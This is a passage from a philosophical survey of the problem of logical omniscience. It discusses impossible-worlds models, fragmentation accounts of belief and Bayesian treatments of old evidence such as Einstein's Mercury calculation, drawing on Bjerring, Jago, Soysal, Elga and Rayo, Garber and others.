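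Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, adds that we can no longer use worlds of this sort to explain what a belief means. The belief's content is just the set of lists that contain a certain sentence, so we may as well talk about the sentence. Jago reached a similar verdict on Cresswell's approach in 2006. One can amend the approach to avoid its worst consequences, but it then treats knowledge as a relation to sentences, and defenders of possible worlds usually criticise theories of that sort.

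Some logicians have tried requiring impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, such as a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. The agent then believes everything that follows in the weaker logic, so it is still omniscient about that logic. This approach also gets the source of ignorance wrong. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, give the example of a computer program that generates proofs in classical logic and misses consequences only because its resources are limited.

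Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, objects that the impossible worlds of paraconsistent logic contain outright contradictions. Someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is a theorem takes seriously the possibility that it is false, but not the possibility that some number both has and lacks a property.

### Bjerring's impossibility result

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in a letter to the logician Graham Priest that he could reason about subtly impossible situations, but would drop a supposition when it led to a blatant impossibility. "It is raining and it is not raining" is blatantly impossible. A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem is also impossible, but most people couldn't show this without relying on what mathematicians have told them. Lewis admitted that he didn't understand how to draw the distinction between subtle and blatant impossibilities.

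The remaining task is therefore to find a set of worlds that includes subtly impossible worlds but no blatantly impossible ones. Bjerring proved that no such set exists under a natural formalization of the task.

Bjerring calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if at most one application of a basic rule of inference produces a sentence and its negation. Take A, "if A then B" and not-B. One step gives B, which contradicts not-B, so this set is blatantly inconsistent. Now take A, B, "if A then (if B then C)" and not-C. It takes two steps to get C, so this set is only subtly inconsistent. The theorem is that no collection of worlds meets all three of these conditions:

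1. Some of the worlds are impossible.
2. Every world is complete, meaning that for each sentence its list contains either that sentence or its negation.
3. None of the worlds is blatantly impossible.

The four-sentence example already shows the problem, because making the world complete moves the contradiction from two steps away to one. A complete world containing those four sentences must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", then one step from B gives C, which contradicts not-C. If it contains the negation, then one step from A gives "if B then C", which contradicts that negation.

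The same thing happens with a proof of any length. Take any complete world that is impossible:

1. Some sentences on its list lead to a contradiction. Write out a proof of this in which each line is on the list already or follows from earlier lines by one simple step.
2. If every line of the proof is on the list, the list contains a sentence and its negation, and the world is blatantly impossible.
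3. If not, find the first line that is missing. Because the world is complete, the negation of that line is on the list.
4. All the earlier lines are on the list, and the missing line follows from them in one step. That step contradicts the negation, so the world is blatantly impossible after all.

Bjerring's own proof uses truth tables. If a complete world assigns every "not" and "if" sentence the correct truth value, given the values of its parts, the world matches a row of an ordinary truth table and is possible. An impossible complete world must therefore assign some "not" or "if" sentence the wrong value, and a single step exposes the mistake. The theorem covers only the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", but Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics, and the line-by-line argument requires only that proofs have simple steps. So a complete world in which the googolth digit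 of pi has the wrong parity must contain an error as simple as a wrong carry in an addition.

If all worlds are complete and the agent gives no weight to blatantly impossible ones, all the weight falls on possible worlds, and the agent's probabilities must satisfy all the ordinary axioms. This is a problem for attempts to find a middle way by choosing the right worlds.

Much depends on the definition of "blatant", however. Bjerring counts the steps needed to expose a contradiction once somebody has the right sentences. The list of sentences true at a complete world is infinite, and the wrong carry could be anywhere on it, so a person might reject every wrong carry they were shown and still have no hope of finding this one. It is therefore not obvious that a competent reasoner must have excluded a world because it contains an elementary mistake that nobody could locate.

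### Leaving some sentences open

The proof requires complete worlds, so one response is to allow incomplete ones. A world can contain the four sentences in the example and leave "if B then C" open, so that the contradiction is still two steps away. Pettigrew's personally possible worlds can avoid the result in a similar way, because they need to settle only the sentences in which the agent has a credence, and the agent has none in most lines of a long proof.

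If the agent is to believe every trivial consequence of what they believe, it seems that each open world should contain every trivial consequence of what is on its list. Bjerring and Skipper show that this requirement is too strong, because a world that meets it contains every consequence of what is on its list, even if the world is incomplete. The first line of a proof follows trivially from the premises, so it must be on the list. The second line follows trivially from what is now on the list, so it must be there too, and so on until the conclusion.

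This reasoning underlies the argument from simple steps. It doesn't depend on worlds, and it also applies to credences. If an agent's credence never falls over a single simple step, it never falls over a thousand, so the agent must be at least as confident of a remote theorem as of the conjunction of the axioms used to prove it.

Anyone who is not omniscient must therefore miss some trivial consequence of what they know. Jago calls such a case an epistemic oversight. These oversights are puzzling because we can't seem to point to one without accusing the person of irrationality. For example, it is hard to see how someone could know that it is windy and snowing without knowing that it is snowing.

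Jago answers that oversights exist but are never clear-cut. A party guest who takes three sweets from a box isn't greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can say where between these numbers "greedy" begins to apply. Similarly, a person may clearly know the premises of a long proof and clearly not know its conclusion. They stop knowing at some step in between, but we can never rightly say that it is this particular step. Jago had suggested earlier, in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, that it is not always determinate whether something is obvious.

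The formal model ranks impossible worlds by the size of the smallest proof that exposes a contradiction in them. The bigger that proof is, the more plausible the world. A world counts as a real possibility for a reasoner if it ranks high enough, but there is no precise cutoff, just as there is none for being tall.

Suppose B is a trivial consequence of things the agent knows. Then no open world makes B false, because a small proof would expose the contradiction, but some may leave B open. If some do, the agent does not know B relative to that set of worlds. Jago therefore also considers an alternative set without the impossible worlds that leave B open, and relative to this set the agent does know B. Since both sets are acceptable, it is indeterminate whether the agent knows B. Jago proves that an agent never determinately fails to know a trivial consequence of what they determinately know.

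This explains why we are reluctant to name the step at which someone's knowledge ends, but it explains less about what a person who can take simple steps is able to do. Bjerring and Skipper agree with Jago that oversights are unavoidable, but they don't accept that indeterminacy is enough to rebut the charge that the agent is incompetent. The model also uses the smallest proof, whether or not the agent could find it.

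Jago's model is about knowledge and contains no credences. If we derived credences by putting weights on its worlds, they could violate the probability laws. A world that leaves A open adds to neither the credence in A nor the credence in not-A, so the two could add up to less than 1.

### Credences that change with reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring stop looking for the right set of worlds and accept all of Nolan's impossible worlds, however unruly. They treat logical competence as an ability to get from one set of credences to another. The employee who has not yet thought about the boss's bike may not believe that today is a bad day to ask, but can come to believe it in a moment.

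The model has two adjustable parts, a set of inference rules and the number *n* of times the agent can apply them. An agent with *n* = 0 can't reason at all, and as *n* grows without limit, the agent becomes able to derive everything the rules allow. Reasoning replaces each open impossible world with one whose list contains the same sentences and possibly others derivable from them within *n* steps. The new world keeps the old one's weight. Possible worlds don't change, because their lists already contain everything that follows from them.

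Suppose an agent is 70% confident that it is raining and has not considered the claim "it is raining or snowing". The agent can take one inference step, and its rules let it infer "A or B" from A.

| Open world | Weight | On the list before reasoning | On the list after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | "it is raining" | "it is raining", "it is raining or snowing" |
| 2 | 0.2 | "it is raining", "it is raining or snowing" | no change |
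| 3 | 0.3 | "it is not raining" | no change |

The agent starts with a credence of 0.7 in rain but only 0.2 in "it is raining or snowing". One step of reasoning raises the second credence to 0.7.

Two theorems generalise the example. They are weaker versions of the two lines that led from coherence to omniscience:

- If B follows from A within *n* steps, and the agent's credence in A is *x*, then some reasoning of at most *n* steps gives the agent a credence of at least *x* in B.
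- If A has a proof from no premises within *n* steps, then some reasoning of at most *n* steps makes the agent certain of A.

These do not lead to omniscience, because the steps add up. If B is *n* steps from A and C is *n* steps from B, then C may be 2*n* steps from A, too far for an agent that can take only *n*.

The model also keeps Bayes' theorem, but it needs a new definition of conditional credence. The usual definition of cr(H given E) fails because, in an impossible world, H and E may both be true while "H and E" is not. Skipper and Bjerring therefore divide the weight of the worlds where H and E are both true by the weight of the worlds where E is true. Bayes' theorem follows from this definition, so the agent can still learn from observation in the usual way.

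Other laws of probability fail. Before reasoning, the agent's credence in "A or B" need not be related to their credences in A and B. Reasoning can also make the agent's credences in a sentence and its negation sum to more than 1. Suppose an agent is certain of P and of "if P then Q", but Q is true in half the open worlds by weight, and not-Q in the other half. One step of reasoning adds Q to every list where it is missing, so the agent's credence in Q correctly rises to 1. But reasoning in this model never removes sentences from lists, so their credence in not-Q remains one half.

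Likewise, an agent with enough steps to calculate a digit of pi would become certain of the right answer but stay half confident of the wrong one. An obvious remedy is to discard worlds when a contradiction turns up on their lists and rescale the remaining weights, but this is an addition to the model. In their work on belief, Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave open how agents should react when they discover that their beliefs are contradictory.

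Francesco Berto and Jago object instead that the model describes what agents can infer, not what they should infer. Taking no steps counts as taking up to *n* steps, so the model never requires an agent to draw any conclusion. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are never obliged to do what they can't, what an agent can infer at least limits what we may demand. They also doubt that a formal theory should demand particular inferences, and cite Harman's point about clutter.

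That answer is fair for most trivial conclusions, but not all. Kelly, with the grizzly cub nearby, is one step from concluding that she is in danger. The model represents her as able to take that step, but to say that she ought to, we need something like Dogramaci's appeal to the questions a person should be interested in.

### Belief as a quick answer

Soysal (2024), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, argues that a short derivation is not always easy to find. A conclusion may be two steps from an agent's beliefs, but there are a great many two-step derivations to try, and a poor search method may take a long time to find the right one. A person may also state the conclusion of a very long proof immediately because they remember it. So the number of steps is a poor guide to what is trivial for a given agent.

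Soysal also thinks that Skipper and Bjerring's account fails to count some of an agent's existing beliefs as beliefs. Ola knows that adding 2 to a number that ends in 2 changes the last digit to 4. She has never thought about 19,822, but if someone asks her what 19,822 + 2 is, she answers immediately. On Skipper and Bjerring's account, she comes to believe the answer after a step of reasoning. Soysal holds that she believed it all along, because believing something is being ready to act on it, as Ola was.

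In Soysal's model, each agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?", with a time limit of a few seconds that can vary with the context. The agent's open worlds are all the lists that contain every sentence to which the algorithm returns "yes" in time and none to which it returns "no" in time. One of these lists contains only those "yes" sentences. A sentence true in all the open worlds must be on that list, so the agent believes exactly the sentences to which the algorithm returns "yes" in time. Knowledge requires at least that the answer is also correct. A human's algorithm returns "?" for the parity of the googolth digit, so neither parity is excluded.

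So far the algorithm could be hopeless at logic. To describe competent agents, Soysal adds conditions such as these:

- The algorithm returns "yes" to not-A exactly when it returns "no" to A.
- If it returns "yes" to A and "yes" to B, each within some time, it returns "yes" to "A and B" within the sum of those times plus a little more.

The small amount of extra time prevents a collapse. Suppose the limit is three seconds, and an agent needs two seconds for A, two for B and perhaps five for "A and B". The agent then believes A and believes B but doesn't yet believe "A and B". Over a long proof, the delays can add up to years. Soysal points out that the case also counts against Jago. If someone taking a timed quiz can answer each of two questions in time but not the question that combines them, what they fail to know doesn't seem indeterminate.

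This is the most realistic of the three accounts, although it is also partly idealised. One of Soysal's optional conditions is that a competent agent would eventually return "yes" to every tautology, but real agents die and have limited memory. Undecidability rules out the corresponding condition for every truth of arithmetic.

It is less clear that the account needs impossible worlds. We find out which worlds are open by looking at the algorithm's answers, so the worlds can't explain those answers. Soysal keeps them because they let us describe learning as ruling out possibilities, and because someone can believe something without being ready to say it. For example, an experienced outfielder knows where a ball will come down for the purpose of catching it, even if they couldn't say where. These are reasonable motives, but Bjerring and Wolfgang Schwarz have objected that unrestricted impossible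 worlds are no longer fully specific ways things might be, which was much of the appeal of talking about worlds.

Soysal suggests in a footnote that the algorithm could return a set of numbers from 0 to 1 instead of "yes" or "no". The probability laws would then hold only where they were added as conditions on the algorithm. Requiring the numbers for A and not-A to add up to 1 would be easy enough. But requiring that credence never fall over a simple step would bring omniscience back, for the same reason as before. Soysal's conditions avoid this for "yes" answers by allowing each step to take a little longer, but she does not say what the corresponding allowance would be for credences.

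## Modelling ignorance of logic as information that is stored but not combined

A person who overlooks a consequence of what they know may have all the information they need but fail to combine it at the right moment. Robert Stalnaker developed this view in *Inquiry* (1984) and later work. It needs only logically possible worlds and does not require the person to believe anything impossible.

### Ignorance of what words mean

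Stalnaker does without impossible worlds because of a theory of what beliefs are. On this theory, as *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) explains it, a person believes P when they are in a state that, under good conditions, they would be in only if P were true. If P entails Q, a state that occurs only when P is true also occurs only when Q is true. So anyone who believes P also believes Q, and everyone believes every necessary truth. Stalnaker accepted this and tried to explain why people nevertheless seem so ignorant.

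Part of the explanation is ignorance of language. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes someone walking around in a T-shirt who says they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. They know it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but they don't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. Stalnaker treats ignorance of mathematics in the same way. If a proposition is just the set of worlds where it is true, there is only one necessary proposition, and everybody believes it. A student may still not know that a certain formula expresses it, which is a contingent fact because people could have used the symbols differently.

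Stalnaker saw that this cannot explain why people miss theorems. Suppose a logician knows that each axiom of a system expresses a truth, and that the system's rules lead only from truths to truths. These facts about language entail that every theorem expresses a truth, so the logician should know of each theorem that it does, but no logician knows this of every theorem. Similarly, a person who understands the sentence "the googolth digit of pi is odd" and knows a method for computing the digits already has enough information about language to settle whether the sentence is true.

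In a more everyday example, Schwarz explained to a 10-year-old daughter why a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with the digits *a* and *b* equals 10*a* + *b*, which is 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as *a* + *b* when divided by 3. At no point in the explanation could she have said "I didn't know that" about either numbers or words.

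### Several bodies of information in one mind

For cases like these, Stalnaker proposed that one mind can contain several separate bodies of information, or fragments, which guide action in different circumstances. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), had illustrated the idea with his own beliefs about the geography of Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that they were parallel. When Lewis put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

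On this account, a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment. Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment contains everything that follows from it by ordinary logic. But something that follows only from two fragments together may be in neither. Keeping the fragments separate also prevents contradictory beliefs from implying everything. Lewis never believed the conjunction of all three claims, because no fragment contained it, so he had no contradiction from which to infer an arbitrary claim, such as that pigs fly.

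Bjerring and Tang give an example without any inconsistency. A football fan knows that it is raining and that AC Milan's game will be cancelled if it rains, but holds these two pieces of information in separate fragments.

| World | Raining? | Game cancelled? | Fragment 1: "it is raining" | Fragment 2: "if it is raining, the game is cancelled" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | open | open | open |
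| 2 | yes | no | open | out | out |
| 3 | no | yes | out | open | out |
| 4 | no | no | out | open | out |

Fragment 1 leaves open world 2 and fragment 2 leaves open world 4, and the game goes ahead in both. So the fan can't tell from either fragment alone that the game is off. Combining the fragments leaves only world 1, where it is off. The model can represent the fan's ignorance without impossible worlds, since all four worlds in the table are possible.

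### Watson and the note

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a theory of decision. In one example, Moriarty gives Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before the deadline, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Reading the note takes a little effort, and Watson may obviously read it.

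Standard theory implies that Watson should not look at the note. The solution is a logical truth, so a coherent Watson is already certain of it and would gain nothing by looking. Suppose the answer is yes or no, the explosion would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and looking means a loss of 1. If Watson is certain of the right answer, answering immediately has an expected loss of 0, so he should not look. If his credence in each answer is one half, answering immediately has an expected loss of 500, so he should look.

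Impossible-worlds models let Watson have incoherent credences in sentences. Besides the trouble with long chains of obvious steps, Elga and Rayo raise a difficulty about choice for this approach. Suppose someone is deciding whether to press a piano key with the ring finger of their left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same act, but incoherent credences may give them different expected utilities. Evidence raises a similar problem, since a person who steps outside might end up with different credences depending on whether we describe what they saw as "sunny and windy" or "windy and sunny". Elga and Rayo don't think these problems are unsolvable, but anyone who allows incoherent credences has to say which descriptions of acts and evidence to use.

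Elga and Rayo's own theory gives a single agent several credence functions, all of them coherent. For example, two people are trying to complete a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other could still use the same knowledge to write an essay, or to answer whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo describe this person with an access table, which lists types of situation and gives a credence function for each. The person's credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is high in situations where someone has mentioned the word and low where nobody has. The rule for action is to maximise expected utility using the credences in the row for one's present situation. An agent whose table has only one row is an ordinary Bayesian.

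Although these credences attach to sets of possible worlds, Watson can be uncertain of the sentence that states the solution, because that sentence is false in worlds where people use "and" or "or" differently. If Watson's present row splits its weight equally between worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false, looking at the note has the higher expected utility.

Watson surely doesn't doubt the meaning of "or". Elga and Rayo reply that a single row doesn't settle what a person believes. They ascribe a belief when the person's dispositions across the whole table are close enough to those of someone who has it. The stuck solver therefore believes that "dreamt" is a word, despite the low number in one row. Similarly, Gottlob Frege understood the logical system he had invented, but did not see that it was inconsistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him. Each obvious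 consequence of Frege's axioms was available to him in some situation, but the one that revealed the inconsistency was available only when he attended to it, which he had not done before Russell's letter.

Elga and Rayo also need to rule out agents who can't reason at all. They require that anyone who understands "and", "or" and "not" be certain, in each situation, that these words work normally for the sentences they are attending to. Someone attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy" can't be more confident of "it is sunny and windy" than of "it is sunny". Sinan Dogramaci pointed out to them that even this is demanding. A poker player may correctly give the next card a 4/52 probability of being an ace, 13/52 of being a heart, and 1/52 of being both. The rule then requires exactly 16/52 for "an ace or a heart", but many sensible players would be slightly off. Elga and Rayo accept this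 as a limitation of a simplified model.

### Choosing what to think about

Moriarty's next trick is a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

This is a contradiction, but few people would see that at a glance. If Watson's credence in it is above 5%, paying looks better than declining. He can also stop and think, which Elga and Rayo treat as another option with an expected utility.

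Watson starts by attending to "S" and "not W". In that situation he is certain that "S and not W" is true exactly when both its parts are, and the probabilities in every row of his table are conditional on this information. Then he attends to "S and not W" together with "S", and sees that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is. He continues in this way and finds that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. The whole sentence therefore requires S, W and "not both", so its probability falls to 0 and he declines the bet. Watson can learn these things by conditionalizing because each is a contingent fact about words, which is false in some of the worlds that had positive probability.

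The choice of each next thought follows the same rule. Midway through, Watson could attend to a fresh part of the sentence, go back over an old part, or enjoy a childhood memory. If he wants the money and thinks a fresh part is likely to yield something new, he should attend to that. Elga and Rayo use their rule to assess Watson's choices from outside. They don't assume that he does the calculations himself, since those would take thought too. They acknowledge that the resulting regress needs more work.

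### Omniscience within a fragment

Bjerring and Tang object that fragments still contain far too much. Suppose a student has two premises in mind, along with the general rules for "not" and "if". The worlds in that fragment are all possible, so every sentence derivable from the premises by those rules is true in all of them. The student therefore knows every such sentence, including some that would take years to derive. Denying that any fragment contains even a few premises together with the rules would avoid this result, but would make it hard to explain why people who know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, reliably conclude that it has many fountains.

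Elga and Rayo's formal model avoids this result because its rows need not contain general rules. If "A" and "B" are the only sentences Watson is attending to, he must be certain how "A and B" works, but he need not be certain how "B and (A and B)" works. Bjerring and Tang find it mysterious that he could have all the parts of the longer sentence in view but not the sentence itself. They also point out that first-year logic students learn rules in their general form. This is a serious problem, because the model can describe someone who applies a rule case by case, but not someone who has the general rule in mind and still misses a remote consequence, as logic students often do.

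*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* finds the same fault in Lewis's own example. The fragment in which Nassau Street runs east–west and the railroad is parallel to it also contains the conclusion that the railroad does not run north–south. So there should be some situation in which Lewis would have acted on that conclusion. But he may never have drawn it, and may have been ready in every situation to walk north or south to follow the track.

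### The mate in two

Schwarz, a self-described poor chess player, imagines making a move that allows a checkmate in two. Someone could explain afterwards that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, which leaves only two replies, each of which allows a mating move. None of this would be new to Schwarz, who already knew that the bishop could go there and how all the other pieces moved. The mistake also doesn't depend on the meaning of any word.

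According to an impossible-worlds model, the player gave some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. Schwarz asks what that situation could have been. Perhaps the bishop couldn't move in it, or could move without threatening anything, but neither is plausibly what the player had in mind. A defender of unrestricted impossible worlds can answer that the world is a list containing "this move is safe" along with the truth about every piece. Such a list represents the oversight accurately enough, but it doesn't show why the player missed the mate, or why a few words of explanation would have revealed it.

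*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* makes a related point, adapted from the philosopher Daniel Greco. Many philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Suppose Lewis is on Nassau Street, wants to reach the railroad and turns off the street at a right angle. Would that get him there in an impossible world where the street and the railroad are parallel, but one runs east–west and the other north–south? There seems to be no answer, so it is unclear what it would mean to act on such a world.

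Schwarz thinks fragmentation is more promising, because the chess player's trouble is in combining information. But the player can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, while failing to combine seven or eight. If one fragment holds all eight facts, the player already has everything that follows from them, and if each fact has its own fragment, the player can't combine even two.

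Overlapping fragments could reproduce the pattern. If every set of three facts had its own fragment, 56 in all, the player could combine any three of the eight facts but no more. This only restates the limit, though, and it still implies that the player knows every consequence of each set of three, however hard to find. Zeynep Soysal has also argued that playing chess doesn't make someone stop knowing the rules or the position. The player needs all of that information for a single task.

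### What a model of retrieval would need

Schwarz concludes that we need a model of how agents store information and retrieve it in a usable form. Retrieval can fail because the relevant memory is badly indexed, or because converting the information into the right format is too hard. Perhaps the stuck crossword solver can easily find "dreamt" by its meaning, but not by its last two letters.

Stalnaker described a simple machine that receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether one of them is odd, and component B does the same for the other. Together their states settle whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't respond to that fact until someone adds a third component that compares A with B. This looks like fragmentation, but the machine also can't respond to whether each number is prime or composite, even though a single component has received the whole number. It lacks a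 process for extracting the answer. The googolth digit of pi seems to be a similar case, because a short definition of pi fixes the digit without any information from a second fragment.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes to explain all limited access in this way. It describes another machine, which tests whether one formula entails another by applying a rule of inference until time runs out. The machine may have time to get from A to B and from B to C, but not from A to C. Because each operation takes time, the model can distinguish a chess player who combines three facts from one who combines eight.

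To apply this model to people, we would need to know what operations human memory and reasoning perform, and how much effort each one takes. We would also need a general account of when access amounts to belief, since a person may be able to state a rule when asked but not to use it in a proof. Schwarz adds that the model shouldn't assume people store everything as sentences. Lewis, for instance, might have had two mental maps of Princeton and never combined them. Retrieval may depend on so many details of a particular mind that no simple general model exists.

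To guide decisions, a retrieval model would also have to supply credences. When the formula-testing machine runs out of time, it stops without supplying any. Watson has to give Moriarty an answer by noon, and whether he should reach for the note depends on how confident he is without it.

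## Learning a theorem compared with learning from observation

In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated how Mercury should move according to general relativity, his new theory of gravity. Mercury's orbit is an oval, and its perihelion, the point nearest the sun, slowly moves round the sun. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gave the observed rate. Einstein wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations. Howson (2017) reports in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that practically all physicists regard Mercury's motion as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests.

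The calculation seems to have given Einstein reason to be more confident in the theory, even though he made no new observation. But a coherent agent who learns only by conditionalizing never learns anything by calculating.

### The problem of old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour turned cases like this into an objection to Bayesian accounts of science in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Let H be general relativity and E the unexplained motion of Mercury. By Bayes' theorem,

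cr(H given E) = cr(H) × cr(E given H) / cr(E).

By 1915 Einstein was certain of E, so cr(E) and cr(E given H) were both 1, and cr(H given E) was equal to cr(H). Conditionalizing on E therefore could not have raised his credence in H. Glymour also gave the examples of Copernicus, who argued from observations that went back many centuries, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already established.

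Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, distinguishes Einstein in 1915, whose confidence in relativity did go up, from a physicist today, who took Mercury's orbit into account long ago and still calls it good evidence for the theory. Garber suggests that it is good evidence for today's physicist because it would have raised their credence if they had not already known it. Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, doubts that there is always a fact about what someone's credences would have been. Perhaps nobody would have thought of the theory without the evidence, or perhaps knowing the evidence once saved the person's life. Eells instead counts something as part of a person's evidence for a theory if learning it did raise their credence in the theory at some earlier time.

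Garber explains the 1915 case by saying that Einstein learned a logical fact, namely that H entails E. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen this as soon as anyone stated the theory, and would have allowed for it in their first credence in H. Garber makes an exception for theories designed to fit a known fact, because their inventor knows from the start that they fit it.

### Giving the entailment its own credence

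Suppose we represent Einstein's discovery with only the sentences H and E. The discovery that H entails E rules out one of the four possible combinations of truth values, the one where H is true and E is false. But Einstein was already certain of E, so he already gave that combination probability zero, and ruling it out changes none of his probabilities. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, explains that an entailment is a stronger claim than the claim that this combination doesn't hold. Anyone who knows E can already rule out the combination, even if H has nothing to do with Mercury.

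I. J. Good had proposed representing the discovery that H entails E as a rise to 1 in cr(E given H), the agent's credence in E given H. Garber replies that for Einstein it was 1 already, because he was certain of E. Even when E is uncertain, Good's proposal doesn't determine how cr(H) should change. It requires only that cr(H and E) equal cr(H), and an agent can make them equal by lowering cr(H), raising cr(H and E), or doing both.

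The agent therefore needs a credence in a third sentence, X, which means that H entails E. Coherence normally requires that credence to be 1 or 0. Garber avoids this by abandoning the idea of one language for all of science. On this view, a Bayesian builds something like a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences relevant to the problem. The calculator treats H, E and X as units with no internal structure, so X can have a credence between 0 and 1. To make X behave like an entailment, Garber adds just one rule, which gives no weight to worlds where H and X are true and E is false.

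The three sentences give eight worlds. The weights below come from Garber's own numerical example, in which the agent is certain of E.

| World | H | E | X: "H entails E" | Weight before the proof | Weight after learning X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | true | true | false | 0.1 | out |
| 3 | true | false | true | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | true | false | false | 0 | out |
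| 5 | false | true | true | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | false | true | false | 0.5 | out |
| 7 | false | false | true | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | false | false | false | 0 | out |

Before the proof, the agent's credence in H is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Conditionalizing on X raises it to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, although the agent's credence in E was already 1. If the agent had found that H does not entail E, worlds 2 and 6 would have remained, and its credence in H would have fallen to 0.1/0.6, or one sixth.

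Learning X raises the agent's credence in H exactly when cr(X given H) is greater than cr(X given not-H). That is, the agent must think the theory more likely to entail the anomaly if the theory is true than if it is false. This follows because, by Bayes' theorem, learning X raises the credence in H when cr(X given H) is greater than cr(X), and cr(X) is a weighted average of these two conditional credences. In the example, cr(X given H) is three quarters and cr(X given not-H) is one sixth.

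Garber's rule about X does not guarantee that learning X raises the credence in H. For example, if worlds 1, 2, 5 and 6 have weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, learning X lowers the credence in H from 0.4 to 0.25. Garber proved that infinitely many credence functions give an increase, but he did not prove that Einstein's should have been one of them.

Richard Jeffrey tried to fill this gap. Let Y be the sentence that H entails not-E. Jeffrey assumes that the agent gives H some credence, is certain of E, is unsure about X and about Y, and is sure that X and Y are not both true. The last assumption is that learning only that H has some definite implication about Mercury, right or wrong, would not lower the agent's credence in H. The argument then runs:

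1. By the last assumption, cr(H given X or Y) is at least as high as cr(H).
2. It is also a weighted average of cr(H given X) and cr(H given Y).
3. But cr(H given Y) is 0, because H and Y together would make E false.
4. Since part of the average is 0, cr(H given X) must be higher than the average, and so higher than cr(H).

Eells objects to the last assumption. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in H and has no idea which way the calculation will go, so X and Y are equally likely. Then cr(H given X or Y) is half of cr(H given X), so it is at most 0.5 and the assumption fails. Jeffrey's conclusion can still be true. If X and Y each have credence 0.1, and cr(H given X) is 0.9, then hearing that the theory implies something about Mercury would lower the credence in H from 0.6 to 0.45, but hearing that it implies the truth would raise it to 0.9.

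How much a theory gains from explaining a known fact also depends on its rivals. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, argue that general relativity gained so much support from explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit because no other available theory explained it. Urbain Le Verrier had suggested an unseen planet, Vulcan, and Hugo von Seeliger a ring of matter round the sun, but neither idea was a serious competitor by 1915. A proof that many incompatible theories entail E would give little support to any one of them. Eva and Hartmann therefore replace X with the claim that H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E. They assume only that H is more likely if this claim is true than if it is false. Einstein's derivation then supports H by making the claim more credible.

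### Objections to Garber

Garber's agent must be certain of every tautology built from the sentences in the calculator, including those too long for anyone to check. Yet the agent may doubt "everything red is red" if it enters that sentence as a single unit. Eells objects that ignorance of logic should be excused by complexity instead. Skipper and Bjerring add that people with limited reasoning resources would overlook consequences in any language, however small. Pettigrew's framework avoids requiring such certainty by combining a separate credence in X with personally possible worlds, so an agent can also be unsure of a long compound sentence that it has not worked through.

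In *The problem of old evidence*, van Fraassen (1988) raises a different objection, that nothing in Garber's theory makes X mean "H entails E". The theory's one rule about X would hold equally well if X meant "H and E". A stubborn Bayesian could insist that Einstein must have conditionalized on something, call it X, and prove the same theorems without having found out what X was.

Adding a second rule is an obvious remedy, but it would leave an agent who is already certain of E with nothing to discover. Under this rule, the agent should be certain of X if, whatever it later learned, it would still be certain of E on the supposition that H is true. An agent who is certain of E gives not-E a credence of 0, and conditionalizing never raises a credence from 0, so the agent will stay certain of E. It must therefore be certain of X from the start. To avoid this, we would have to ask what credences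 Einstein would have had without knowing about Mercury, and van Fraassen sees no good way to answer that.

The objection does show that rules about credences don't give X its meaning, but they don't give E its meaning either. As Garber points out, the calculator also treats E as a unit, and the scientist using it has to know what E means and which observations would establish it. The scientist can likewise know that X is about entailment and that a derivation would establish it. Someone can become certain of E by observing Mercury through telescopes for years without deriving E from relativity, so a user of the calculator should not accept the second rule.

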